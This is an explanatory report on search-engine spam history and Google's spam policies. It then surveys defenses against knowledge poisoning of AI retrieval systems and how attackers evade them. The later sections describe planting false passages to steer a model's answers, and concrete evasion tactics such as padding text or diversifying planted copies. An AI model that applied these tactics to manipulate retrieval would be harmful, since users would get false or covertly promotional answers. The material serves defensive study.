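When a trick worked, search companies usually changed what their rankings rewarded, and spammers then faked or bought the new signals. Search companies based some changes on a page's content and others on its source. Later, they increasingly judged conduct, meaning what a site's owner did to rank and why. Google's changes are the best documented, though many of the figures for how well they worked come only from Google.

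### Words, then links

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by their words. Farooq (2019), in *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web*, describes the usual way to score how well a page *p* matches a query *q*:

score(*p*, *q*) = Σ TF(*t*) · IDF(*t*).

The sum covers every query word *t* that appears on the page. TF is the word's share of all the words on the page, and IDF is larger for words that few pages contain. A spammer can't control how many other pages use a word but can easily repeat it on their own page. If "weedkiller" is six of the 300 words on the company's page, its TF is 0.02. Adding the word 54 times raises TF to 60/354, or about 0.17, and multiplies the word's contribution to the score by more than eight.

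Spammers also put long lists of unrelated words on a page so that it would match many searches. They filled "meta" tags, which hold descriptions that visitors don't see, with so many keywords that most search engines stopped using the tags. When search engines began to penalise copied text, spammers turned to "article spinning", which means rephrasing other people's pages.

Search engines used links to judge the source instead, and spammers responded with link farms and link exchanges. TrustRank counted only links that traced back to trusted sites, which gave spammers a reason to get links from those sites. Search engines also treated the words of a link as a description of the page it led to, so a group of people could push a page up the rankings for a phrase that never appeared on it. In 2006, a Google search for "miserable failure" returned pages about George W. Bush and Michael Moore.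 Some search engines favoured old domains because spam sites rarely last long, and Farooq notes that this made expired domains more attractive to spammers.

### Panda and Penguin

By 2010, "content farms" were paying people small sums to write huge numbers of shallow articles on whatever the public was searching for. The articles were readable and often original, so tests for repetition or random words would have flagged few of them.

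On 24 February 2011, Google announced an update, later known as Panda, that lowered the rankings of sites with shallow or copied content. Its engineers had asked human testers questions such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card. The engineers then looked for measurable features that separated the sites testers trusted from the ones they didn't.

Panda analyzed the content of pages, but Google told site owners in May 2011 that poor pages in one part of a site could lower the rankings of the rest. It suggested deleting those pages, improving them or moving them to a different domain. HubPages, which published articles by thousands of writers, began giving each writer a separate subdomain that summer, and its chief executive told The Wall Street Journal that some writers' traffic had recovered. Separate subdomains were fairer to good writers, but a spammer could also use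 them to keep bad pages from lowering the rankings of better ones.

Google reported that the first Panda update noticeably changed the results of 11.8% of US searches, though this figure doesn't show whether the results improved. It also found that the update had dealt with 84% of the few dozen domains that users of a Chrome extension had blocked most often. This was a genuine test because Google hadn't used the extension's data to build Panda, but Google ran it and it covered only the domains users blocked most.

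Penguin followed on 24 April 2012. It lowered the rankings of sites that broke Google's existing rules, particularly through keyword stuffing and manipulated links, so even a well-written page could now lose its position because of how its owner had obtained links. Google estimated that the update would noticeably affect 3.1% of English-language searches.

Penguin also made it easier to harm a competitor by buying bad links to the competitor's site. In October 2012, Google introduced a tool that let site owners list links they wanted Google to ignore. In September 2016, it changed Penguin to discount manipulated links instead of demoting the whole site.

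Discounting a link protects innocent sites, but it also weakens the deterrent. Suppose a bought link costs *c*, earns *g* if Google doesn't notice it, and has a probability *p* of being noticed. If Google only ignores the links it notices, buying one pays when

(1 − *p*)*g* > *c*.

If Google also imposes a penalty that costs the site *L*, buying a link is profitable only when (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL* > *c*. Suppose a hypothetical link costs $30 (*c*), would earn $100 if undetected (*g*), and has a 60% chance of detection (*p*). On average, the buyer makes $10 without a penalty and loses $110 with a $200 penalty.

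Spammers continued to sell links through private blog networks. The links that Van Goethem and colleagues bought worked better in Bing than in Google, which is some independent evidence that Google's defenses had an effect.

### Hacked pharmacy results, 2010 to 2013

Google had not designed Panda or Penguin to deal with spammers who hacked good sites, which already had useful content and honest links. *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning* (Leontiadis, Moore and Christin, 2014) covers what happened to this tactic over the same years. The researchers collected more than five million search results, mainly for 218 queries about prescription drugs. Criminals had hacked many of the high-ranking sites and were redirecting people who arrived from a search to businesses that paid for the traffic, such as unlicensed pharmacies.

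The share of results that redirected people in this way rose from about 30% in late 2010 to a peak of nearly 60% in late 2012, despite countermeasures by search engines and browser makers. The figures apply to a few unusually lucrative searches, so they are poor evidence of how much of the web's search traffic criminals controlled. *Investigating the abuse of search engines to promote illicit online pharmacies* (2011) reports that redirecting sites and other pharmacy spam had largely crowded legitimate health sites out of the top results for people looking for medicine.

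Site owners got faster at removing the hackers' code. Leontiadis and colleagues found that the median clean-up time fell from around 30 days in 2010 to around 15 days by late 2013. The 2011 article reports an earlier median of 47 days, measured from the first to the last time a site appeared in the results while redirecting, and 16% of the sites were still infected when its observations ended. The initial clean-up time is therefore less certain than the later improvement.

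Faster clean-up didn't solve the problem because criminals hacked more sites. If they hack λ sites a day and each stays hacked for an average of *T* days, the number hacked at any moment is roughly

*N* = λ*T*.

Halving *T* halves *N* only if λ stays the same. If criminals also hack twice as many sites a day, *N* doesn't change. Leontiadis and colleagues found that the number of distinct infections rose considerably over the period.

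The intermediaries who directed the traffic were harder to replace. A few handled much of it throughout the study, mostly from servers on a small number of networks. Leontiadis and colleagues suggest that defenders could act there. Wang and colleagues tracked a network of hacked sites whose operator rarely had to replace one, and they took this as a sign that defenders had put little pressure on the network.

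### SpamBrain and the problem of measuring success

Google launched SpamBrain, a machine-learning system for detecting spam, in 2018 and has used it against both spam content and manipulated links. In December 2022, Google began using it to identify sites that buy links and sites that exist mainly to sell them. Google then cancels the benefit of those links.

Google reported that SpamBrain found nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and five times as many in 2022 as in 2021, a nearly thirtyfold rise in two years. SpamBrain may have found more because it improved or because there was more spam to find, and Google didn't publish the number of spam sites it missed. Outsiders also have a harder time evaluating the system because Google keeps its details secret, which makes it more difficult for spammers to evade.

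In an independent study, *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues monitored 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Google's updates improved the results for a while, but spam returned.

An older technique also kept working during SpamBrain's first years. In 2016, Du and colleagues described spammers who made reputable sites display an advertisement by entering its text as a search query on those sites. *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion* (2024) found more than 11 million distinct such advertisements, for drugs, stolen data, counterfeit goods and other illegal offers. Spammers used tens of thousands of high-ranking sites, and their advertisements appeared in the results of all four search engines in the study.

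### The March 2024 policies

On 5 March 2024, Google announced three new spam policies. Google's current versions define them as follows.

| Policy | What it prohibits | One of Google's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired domain abuse | Buying an expired domain and filling it with content of little value, mainly to manipulate rankings | Casino content on a former elementary school's site |
| Scaled content abuse | Generating many pages of little value, mainly to manipulate rankings | Using generative AI to produce many pages without adding anything useful |
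| Site reputation abuse | Publishing third-party content on an established site, mainly because of that site's ranking signals | A low-quality page about "best casinos" on a medical site |

All three policies target conduct, because each depends on why someone published the content. So a bookshop can still buy an old domain, and a company can still write with AI. The scaled content policy applies "no matter how it's created", so Google doesn't have to prove that a machine wrote the text. But a crawler can't observe anyone's purpose, so Google has to infer it from the content and the history of the source, and a spammer can disguise both. If the weedkiller company buys the gardening club's domain and publishes a few decent articles beside the fake reviews, Google will find it much harder to establish the company's purpose.

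Google began enforcing the policies on expired domains and scaled content that month. In its announcement, *New ways we’re tackling spammy, low-quality content on Search*, Google forecast that this and earlier work would reduce low-quality, unoriginal results by 40%, and it later raised the figure to 45%. Google measured the reduction itself and didn't release the data.

Google began enforcing its policy against site reputation abuse in May, after giving site owners two months to prepare. Search Engine Roundtable reported on 22 April that Forbes had already blocked its coupon directory, so the threat of a penalty had changed at least one large publisher's behaviour before Google imposed any.

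Site owners could also move the offending content, but Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024) warned that moving it to another established site might create the same violation there. Moving it to a new domain was "far less likely to be an issue" if the domain had no reputation to exploit. A payday-loan review that counted as spam on a university's site could therefore be acceptable on a site of its own. The spam policies also prohibit creating new subdomains or sites to keep breaking the rules, and Google can respond by removing more of the offender's pages from its results. This only partly stops spammers who change domains, because Google still has to recognise that the same people run the new one.

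### The dispute over site reputation abuse

The policy on site reputation abuse affected respected publishers as well as spammers. Google's *Defending Search users from “Parasite SEO” spam* uses the example of a payday-loan company that pays a well-known site to publish its pages. Readers and ranking systems treat the pages as the work of a trusted site, and more honest competitors rank lower as a result. Google normally assumes that a page is about as good as the rest of its domain, but under the policy it judges the section hosting such pages separately. Google argues that the section loses only a benefit it hadn't earned, and so isn't being demoted.

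Third-party content can be an ordinary source of income for publishers. News Media Europe's *Defending news readers from the overreach of Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025) describes a local newspaper that accepts a sponsored article to help pay for its reporting. The trade group considers this a legitimate commercial agreement and accuses Google of dictating how the press may earn money.

Publishers also complained that they couldn't tell how to comply. *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* (Kirkwood, 2025) relays one case from the head of a publishers' association. A publisher dropped its outside coupon suppliers and brought the work in-house, but Google penalised it anyway and its coupon traffic never recovered. The article also quotes Thomas Höppner, a lawyer for the complainants, who alleges that Google launched its own coupon services after penalising its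 rivals. Both accounts come from one side of the dispute, and Google points out that a German court dismissed a similar claim and found the policy reasonable.

Part of the confusion arose because Google changed how it treated editorial supervision. The March 2024 version of the policy covered only content that the site's owner didn't closely oversee. Google dropped that condition in November, after reviewing licensing deals and partial-ownership arrangements between publishers and their suppliers, and began treating such content as third-party no matter how closely the publisher was involved.

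In November 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires Google to rank sites on fair and non-discriminatory terms. The Commission aimed to finish within a year and could have fined Google up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover for a violation. Google offered concessions in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026), and announced the final changes on 28 August.

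Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) bases enforcement on the searcher's location, so the same page can rank differently in Dublin and London. Since 30 August, a "manual action", a penalty that follows a human review, has affected the offending section only in searches from outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). In searches from inside the area, Google may rank the section separately from the rest of the site.

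As a simplified example, suppose a casino page would score 40 on its own and gets another 30 from the newspaper that hosts it. Its total of 70 beats an independent casino site with 55. Separation eventually removes the 30, which puts the page behind its competitor, while a penalty could push it well below 40 or out of the results. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, notes that the two may often have much the same result, but Google gives no timetable for separation. A section doesn't lose the main site's ranking signals immediately, so a short campaign could make its money before then.

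ITIF, a US think tank critical of the DMA, warns in *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) that the concession could let more spam benefit from reputable sites. Whether it does depends on how quickly and how often Google separates sections, and Google has published no figures on either.

Google also began considering editorial supervision again, this time worldwide. Its reviewers check whether a section matches the host site's design and quality, whether someone takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. Google would probably accept a coupon section that the publisher helps curate and links to from its home page, but probably not an unsigned article about cannabis oil that was copied from a marketplace and can't be reached from the publication's menus.

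The Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of the policy and said it would monitor the replacement, according to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026). As of late November 2026, the Commission appears not to have fined Google over this policy or formally closed the case. The €890 million in fines it imposed on Google that July were for separate violations, namely favouring Google's own services in search and restricting businesses on Google Play.

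### New wording for AI answers

On 15 May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to include "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search". According to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026), Google described this as a clarification and added no new rules. The existing bans, including those on cloaking, bought links and mass-produced pages, now explicitly cover attempts to influence the AI summaries above search results and the conversational AI Mode.

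Google also relies on its existing penalties. Automated systems look for violations, human reviewers examine some sites, and an offending site may rank lower or disappear from the results. Google hasn't reported how many sites it has penalised for manipulating AI answers. It released its third spam update of 2026 in August, but Rijo notes that the update came without a blog post or new spam categories, so outsiders can't tell whether it affected such manipulation.

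Microsoft's guidelines for Bing had already prohibited a narrower tactic, prompt injection, under threat of demotion or removal. Covert promotion doesn't require giving the model commands, so a page of fake weedkiller reviews wouldn't break that rule.

Google's wider definition could cover those reviews, but some of its detailed rules date from when spammers mainly wanted links and visitors. The link-spam policy covers paid articles and press releases with links intended to improve rankings. The site reputation policy exempts press-release services. It also exempts forums and comment sections, which fall under a separate policy on user-generated spam. A company that wants an AI answer to repeat its name can leave out the links. If it sends a dull but accurate press release to a hundred news sites, Google would have to decide whether the company wrote it for readers or for the model.

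## Can content checks find poisoned passages in AI retrieval?

An AI system can check text much later than a search engine does, after retrieval has narrowed millions of passages to the five or ten the model will read. At that point, it can take the question into account and use more computation per passage. It can judge each passage alone or compare the passages. In published tests, some of these checks cut an attack's success rate from over 90% to a few percent, but the results depend heavily on how many passages the attacker planted and whether the attacker knew about the check.

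### Checking one passage at a time

The oldest of these checks uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. The model goes through the text and gives each token (a word or part of one) a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of *n* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *P*(*wᵢ* | *w*₁ … *wᵢ*₋₁)).

If the model gave every token a probability of one in 20, the perplexity would be 20. Ntoulas and colleagues used a simpler version of the same idea when they computed a score from runs of three words. A filter drops any passage whose perplexity is above a chosen limit, which makes sense against attacks that add odd strings of tokens to a text to get it retrieved.

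Attackers can evade perplexity filters by having a language model write the planted text. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that the perplexities of planted and clean texts overlapped considerably, although an earlier study had reported a marked difference. In the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, a perplexity filter barely affected the basic PoisonedRAG attack. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o-mini, the filter lowered the attack's success rate from 62% to 60%, and the share of correct answers stayed at 27%.

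Edemacu, Shashidhar and colleagues, in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, proposed a filter based on a different clue. To meet both the retrieval and generation conditions, a planted text tends to repeat words from the question and from the attacker's answer. Their filter, FilterRAG, works as follows:

1. The system retrieves more passages than it needs, such as four when the main model will read two.
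2. A small language model answers the question from each passage separately.
3. The filter counts how often the passage uses words close in meaning to those in the question and that answer.
4. It divides the count by the number of different words in the passage.
5. It discards the passage if the result, called the frequency density, is 0.2 or more.

Suppose a planted paragraph says that a weedkiller is harmless to dogs. If it contains 40 different words and 12 matches, its density is 0.3 and the filter discards it. An honest paragraph with 12 matches among 90 different words has a density of 0.13, so the filter keeps it.

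Edemacu and colleagues tested this on Natural Questions with GPT-4o, using two planted and two clean passages per question. The filter cut attack success from 86% to 3% and raised accuracy from 12% to 77%. Accuracy was 83% with an unpoisoned collection, and the researchers attribute gaps like this mostly to clean passages that the filter mistakenly discarded.

The results depend heavily on the threshold. In a test on MS MARCO, another set of search questions, a threshold of 0.1 held attack success to 5% but cut accuracy to 62%. At 0.5, attack success was 54%. A second version, ML-FilterRAG, replaces the threshold with a trained classifier that also uses perplexity and other features. It raised accuracy on Natural Questions to 80% with the same 3% attack success, but its training examples included planted texts of the same kind as those in the test.

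An attacker could probably get past the density filter by padding the planted paragraph. Adding 30 unrelated words would reduce its density from 12/40 to 12/70, or 0.17, which is low enough to pass. But the padding might also make the paragraph less likely to be retrieved. Edemacu and colleagues tested only unpadded PoisonedRAG texts. They also didn't measure how much computing time the filter adds by running a small model on every candidate.

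### Safety-aware retrieval

In *ShieldRAG* (2026), Yang, Zheng and colleagues built a check for toxic passages into the retriever. They had few labelled examples to train on, so they used a large language model to rewrite toxic passages as harmless ones, then trained a smaller model to do the reverse. The smaller model could then turn any amount of ordinary text into toxic examples. They trained this model and a safety scorer against each other, so the model learned to produce subtler examples and the scorer learned to recognise them.

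The finished retriever gives document *d* a combined score for question *q*,

*S*(*q*, *d*) = *u*(*q*, *d*) + λ*s*(*d*),

where *u* is relevance, *s* is the estimated probability that the document is safe, and λ sets how much safety counts. It also drops documents that look too toxic, however relevant they are.

Yang and colleagues planted toxic passages amounting to 0.05% of each collection. On Natural Questions, an ordinary retriever returned at least one of them in its top five results for 87% of questions, while ShieldRAG did so for none. With ShieldRAG, the share of GPT-4o's answers that were harmful, or were refusals caused by the toxic text, fell from 19% to 0.5%. GPT-4o's average accuracy across four datasets rose from 57% to 65%, slightly above the 63% it had reached without an attack. ShieldRAG was also faster than the four language models the team tried as separate safety checkers.

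These results are nearly perfect, but toxic text is much easier to recognise than a false claim. A polite paragraph saying that a weedkiller won't hurt dogs contains no abuse, so nothing in it would lead ShieldRAG to mark it down. Yang and colleagues treat planted false facts as a separate problem.

### Looking for passages that are too alike

An attacker who plants several texts for one question usually wants them all to give the same answer and may generate them from the same instructions, so the texts come out very similar. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) measured this similarity on MS MARCO, using a scale on which 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. Planted passages had an average similarity of 0.976 to one another, compared with 0.309 for honest passages.

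The RAGDefender defense first estimates how many retrieved passages are planted, then identifies which ones. Suppose the system has retrieved three planted passages about the weedkiller and two genuine ones.

1. A clustering program divides the five passages into two groups by similarity. Here it puts the three planted passages in one group and the two honest ones in the other.
2. RAGDefender finds the five most distinctive words in the set and counts the passages that contain more than half of them. The three planted passages all repeat the product's name, "dogs" and "harmless", so the count is three.
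3. Three is more than half of the five passages, so RAGDefender assumes that the larger group is planted and sets *N*, the estimated number of planted passages, to 3. With a count of two or fewer, it would have chosen the size of the smaller group.
4. It compares all ten possible pairs and keeps the *N*(*N* − 1)/2 = 3 most similar. These are the three pairs of planted passages.
5. Each passage gets a score equal to the sum of the squared similarities of its pairs on that list. If every planted pair has a similarity of 0.95, each planted passage scores 2 × 0.95² ≈ 1.8, and the honest ones score 0. RAGDefender removes the three highest.

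The two stages correct each other's mistakes. In a test where planted passages outnumbered others six to one, the attack success rate averaged 34% with the first stage alone, 52% with the second alone, and 5% with both.

RAGDefender can work even when most of the passages are planted. It reduced attack success from 89% to 2% on Natural Questions with Gemini 1.5 Pro, when there were four planted passages for every legitimate one. It runs on an ordinary processor and makes no extra calls to the language model.

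This method can fail, however, when an attacker plants only one passage. If RAGDefender correctly estimates that *N* is 1, it takes the two most similar passages and removes one of them. The planted passage has no other planted passage to resemble, so those two may well both be legitimate. RAGDefender also always removes something when it uses this clustering method, because two groups can never give an estimate of zero. (It estimates *N* differently for questions that need facts from several passages.) Without an attack, this did little harm on Natural Questions, where accuracy fell by 2% with Gemini and didn't change measurably with the other models.

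That test favoured the defense. For each question from Natural Questions, Kim and colleagues supplied one passage with the answer and four irrelevant ones, so the genuine passages were unlikely to resemble one another. On the web, a dozen legitimate gardening sites might copy the same warning from the product label. A defense that treats close similarity as evidence of an attack could discard the warning and keep a passage that differs from it, which might be the false one.

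TrustRAG also starts by grouping the passages, but then checks them against information the model learned in training. It splits the passages into two groups and looks for one whose passages are suspiciously similar. It discards that group if its passages share many words but keeps all the passages if they share few, because a group with one planted passage and some honest ones will have less overlap than a group of planted copies. The model then generates information about the question from its training, compares this with the remaining passages, sets aside conflicting or irrelevant ones, and bases its answer on the more reliable source.

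With a single planted text, most of the protection comes from the second stage. Zhou and colleagues tested PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The attack succeeded 73% of the time without a defense, 50% with only the grouping stage and 9% with both stages.

But the model could answer 70% of these questions correctly without retrieving anything. On HotpotQA, where it could answer only 38% from memory, attacks still succeeded 18% of the time against the full defense. Someone asking about a weedkiller launched last month would get even less protection, because the model would have no memory of it to compare with the planted claim.

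### How many planted passages can a vote survive?

A system can also have the model answer from each passage separately, then choose the final answer by vote. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a defense called RobustRAG based on this idea. Because the model reads each passage alone, a planted passage can corrupt only one of the separate answers.

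Suppose a question has a fixed set of possible answers and the system retrieves ten passages. Seven support the right answer and three support the same wrong one, so the right answer leads by four. An attacker then replaces *m* of the ten passages. In the worst case, every passage removed supported the right answer and every new one supports that wrong answer.

| Planted passages (*m*) | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the runner-up |
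|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |

Each replacement therefore reduces the lead by two. If the right answer began with *a* votes and the runner-up with *b*, the right answer is certain to win when *a* − *m* > *b* + *m*, or

*a* − *b* > 2*m*.

A lead of four votes is safe against one planted passage, but two can force a tie. This holds whatever the attacker writes, because each passage gets only one vote.

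The danger may be smaller than this worst case. Planted passages push out the lowest-ranked honest ones, so Xiang and colleagues count only the votes of the passages certain to remain and require a lead of more than *m* among those. If the two lowest-ranked passages had both supported the wrong answer, the other eight would be split seven to one, and two planted passages could bring the vote only to seven against three.

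Most questions don't come with a list of answers, and a simple vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each separate answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and keeps those that enough answers share. The model then answers the question from those keywords alone. To work out the guarantee, Xiang and colleagues go through every set of keywords an attacker could produce and check the worst resulting answer. Another version, for longer texts, combines the model's predictions for each next word.

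On RealtimeQA, a dataset of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered 71% of questions correctly without an attack. Assuming one planted passage in ten, it guaranteed correct answers to 38%. That figure is a lower bound for any attack within the assumed limit, so it can't be compared directly with accuracy under one particular attack. In tests with actual attacks, RobustRAG cut attack success rates from over 90% to about 10%.

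The guarantee can't apply when most of the passages are the attacker's. The largest possible lead among ten passages is ten, so no lead can exceed 2*m* once *m* reaches five. If six planted passages agree, the attacker's answer wins six to four even if every honest passage is right. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a person with only those passages couldn't answer reliably either.

An attacker needs far fewer planted passages in a data void. If only three of the ten passages address the question and the model answers "I don't know" from the other seven, the right answer leads three to zero. Two planted passages could displace two of those three and win two to one. The operator also can't tell from the votes how many passages are planted, and so has to assume a limit. A low limit is risky because one company can publish the same claim on many sites and get a vote from each.

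Voting treats agreement between passages as evidence that a claim is true, while RAGDefender's clustering treats very close agreement as evidence that someone planted it. If an attacker plants three near-identical passages among five, clustering will probably catch them, but a vote will pick the attacker's answer. If three honest sites quote the same label, a vote will pick the right answer, but clustering may discard the sites. ReliabilityRAG looks for contradictions instead and, according to *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), keeps a set of passages in which it has found none.

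Adding legitimate passages helps even without a vote, as the benchmark's results on Natural Questions showed. The effect grew as Zhang and colleagues added more. On MS MARCO, two rounds of additions cut the success rate of the basic PoisonedRAG attack from 81% to 30% and then to 8%, and that of the more resistant CorruptRAG variant from 96% to 66% and then to 44%. The added passages filled more of the five places in the results and gave the model more evidence against the false answer. Retrieving more passages per question didn't help in the same way on the original Natural Questions collection, since it mostly brought in irrelevant text.

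An operator can follow this advice for a company handbook by making sure several documents state each important fact, but nobody can do that for every obscure topic on the web.

### Keeping passages apart inside the model

RobustRAG needs a separate model call for each group of passages. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents SDAG, a method that keeps passages partly separate within a single call. SDAG changes the model's attention, the mechanism by which it uses earlier tokens to interpret each new one.

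When the model processes the third passage in a prompt, it can normally use the first two, so a planted passage can change how the model represents a legitimate passage that comes after it. SDAG prevents this with a table of permissions, *A*. The entry for tokens *r* and *c* is 1 if the model may use token *c* when processing token *r*, and 0 if not. When processing the third passage, the model can use the instructions and the earlier part of that passage, but not the first two passages. It can still use everything when processing the question and generating the answer.

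SDAG stops planted passages from distorting how the model processes legitimate ones, but they can still influence the answer directly, so it offers no guarantee like RobustRAG's. It also reduced accuracy when there was no attack, although brief extra training made up the loss. SDAG requires changing the model's attention, so it can't be used with models available only through a company's online service.

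The table compares the defenses on Natural Questions, with planted texts in the style of PoisonedRAG. Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG and RobustRAG on Llama 3.1 8B, and Dekel and colleagues tested RAGDefender and SDAG on a Llama model of the same size.

| Defense | Planted texts per question | Attack success, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
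| TrustRAG | 1 | 73% → 9% | 26% → 82% | About twice the time, with three model calls |
| TrustRAG | 5 | 98% → 2% | 2% → 83% | As above |
| RobustRAG | 1 | 73% → 27% | 26% → 51% | About 12 times the time, with 11 model calls |
| RobustRAG | 5 | 98% → 83% | 2% → 11% | As above |
| RAGDefender | 1 of 5 retrieved | 41% → 33% | 33% → 28% | No extra model calls |
| RAGDefender | 2 of 5 retrieved | 52% → 19% | 25% → 35% | As above |
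| SDAG | 1 of 5 retrieved | 41% → 17% | 33% → 37% | No extra model calls |
| SDAG | 2 of 5 retrieved | 52% → 39% | 25% → 23% | As above |

The two studies used different planted texts and retrievers, so their results aren't directly comparable. With one planted text and no defense, the attack succeeded 73% of the time in one study and 41% in the other.

RobustRAG fails against five planted texts, as expected from the voting condition. RAGDefender and SDAG have opposite strengths, so Dekel and colleagues also combined them. With two planted passages out of five, the combination had a lower attack success rate than RAGDefender alone (16% versus 19%) but also lower accuracy (31% versus 35%).

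A defense can lower the attack success rate much more than it raises accuracy. With one planted passage, SDAG cut attack success by 24 percentage points but raised accuracy by only four. Dekel and colleagues explain that the model sometimes gave a different wrong answer, taken from an irrelevant passage or its own memory. In those cases, the defense prevents the attacker's intended answer, but the user still gets a wrong one.

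The choice of measure can even change which defense performs best. Dahal and Xiong found that defenses ranked differently depending on, for example, whether a test counted every mention of the false answer or only answers that endorsed it.

### What happens when the attacker knows the defense?

Most of these figures come from fixed attacks, in which the researchers generated texts without trying to beat the defense being tested. A few studies also tested attacks designed to beat the defense.

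Kim and colleagues tested RAGDefender against attackers who knew how it worked and made their passages less alike. The tests used MS MARCO, with two planted passages for every genuine one. Attackers who minimised the similarity among their texts succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 97% without a defense. The success rate was 12% when they replaced words with synonyms, 8% when they paraphrased, and 13% when they mixed tactics. Adapting helped the attackers only a little, since ordinary PoisonedRAG texts had succeeded 4% to 10% of the time at the same ratio, depending on the model.

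The attackers may have gained so little because all their passages had to give the same answer to the same question, which limits how much the passages can differ. But the researchers tested only a few ways of rewriting and left stronger adaptive attacks to future work. They also found that planting many more passages could overwhelm the defense. On HotpotQA with a small Llama model, attack success rose from 8% with equal numbers of planted and other passages to 82% when planted passages outnumbered the others 100 to 1.

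Zhou and colleagues varied the meaning, logic and style of the five texts they planted for each question. On Natural Questions with Mistral Nemo 12B, this raised attack success against TrustRAG from 1% to 8%. This is a useful test of variety, but a determined attacker could keep revising the texts until they evaded the defense.

Dekel and colleagues let their attacker choose from five candidate texts for each question. Attacks on SDAG succeeded 23% of the time with the text closest to the honest passages and 15% of the time with the one farthest away. SDAG still did better than ordinary attention against an attacker who could read the honest passages first and another who rewrote the text after seeing the system's answer.

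An attacker can benefit from making a planted passage resemble the legitimate ones, which should also help it evade clustering. Clustering defenses look for groups of similar passages, so they work best against an attacker who plants several copies. A single, carefully written passage that blends in with the others takes less effort to place and is harder to find.

RobustRAG's guarantee is the only result here that covers every possible text, including text written by an attacker who has read the source code. But it holds only for questions that qualify, and only if the attacker plants no more passages than the operator assumed.

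Attacks have also continued to improve. *Cordon-MAS* (2026) describes Confundo, an attack that trains a language model to write planted texts that still work after the system splits, reranks or paraphrases them. The paper argues that filters are fragile because they must detect the poison first, and an attacker can optimise against the detector. *ToxicRAG* (2026) presents an attack that needs only one document, written as a coherent account that cites supposedly independent authorities. Its experiments didn't include defenses, so it is unknown how well current ones would work against it.

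### Why a false claim can look normal

A passage about the weedkiller could contain the sentence "It is safe for dogs once the spray has dried" or "It is unsafe for dogs even after the spray has dried." Both sentences are fluent, relevant and about the same length. Which one is false depends on what the chemical does to dogs, and no measurement of the wording can reveal that. A perplexity filter might even rate the false one as less suspicious if it happens to use more common phrases.

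The detectors that work well find side effects of the attack, such as too many words from the question or several nearly identical passages. An attacker can reduce these side effects without making the claim any less false. *RAGSentinel* (2026) makes this point about defenses that use only the surface of a text, since the attacker controls everything they examine. Honest pages can also show these signs. For example, a manufacturer's FAQ page repeats each question and answers it directly because that is useful to readers.

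Outside fact-checking would add evidence that the attacker hasn't written. For the weedkiller, a system could take the claim about dogs from the retrieved passage, find the product in a regulator's register, and compare the claim with the approved safety instructions. This could protect a system even where voting fails. The number of planted passages would matter much less, because ten copies of a lie would all contradict the same official record.

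TrustRAG already does something similar by comparing passages with the model's memory. When Zhou and colleagues removed the stage that resolves conflicts, the system became much more vulnerable, even with its other defenses in place. But memory is a poor reference for new or obscure facts, which are a main reason for using retrieval. Xiang and colleagues assumed that the model's memory was unavailable or unreliable, because a model that knew the answer wouldn't need retrieval.

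A fact-checker that searches the open web could also find the attacker's other pages and count them as confirmation. It needs a reference that is hard to edit and that somebody has chosen in advance. This is feasible for drug doses, company filings or pesticide labels, but much less so for a question such as which weedkiller is best, because no official record holds the answer. Fact-checking also would not catch covert promotion in which every statement is true.

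## How can AI retrieval use source reputation alongside content checks?

A content filter can't identify which of two fluent claims about a weedkiller is false. Source reputation helps when one claim comes from the pesticide regulator and the other from an unknown blog. An AI system can use reputation to rank passages and to decide how seriously to take a detector's warning.

### Multiplying relevance by a source weight

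The simplest scheme multiplies a document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source:

score(*q*, *d*) = sim(*q*, *d*) × λ(*s*).

In *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026) tested this on 120 health documents. Ten contained false or misleading medical claims that the researchers had written to resemble the test questions. They set the weights by hand.

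| Source type | λ |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

Suppose a forum post that calls the weedkiller harmless to dogs has a similarity of 0.9, and the regulator's page has 0.6. The post would rank first on similarity alone, but with these weights (0.4 for the forum and 0.9 for the regulator) it scores 0.36 and the regulator's page scores 0.54. An honest site of unknown type would score even lower than the forum at the same similarity, so the weights also penalize newcomers for other people's abuse.

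With the weights, the share of on-topic documents among the top five rose from 0.48 to 0.72 over ten questions. Planted documents fell only from 16 to 14 of the 50 top-five places, a difference that could easily be chance with so few questions. Four questions improved, four stayed the same and two got worse. The two got worse apparently because the weights also pushed down legitimate documents of low-rated types, which let planted ones move up.

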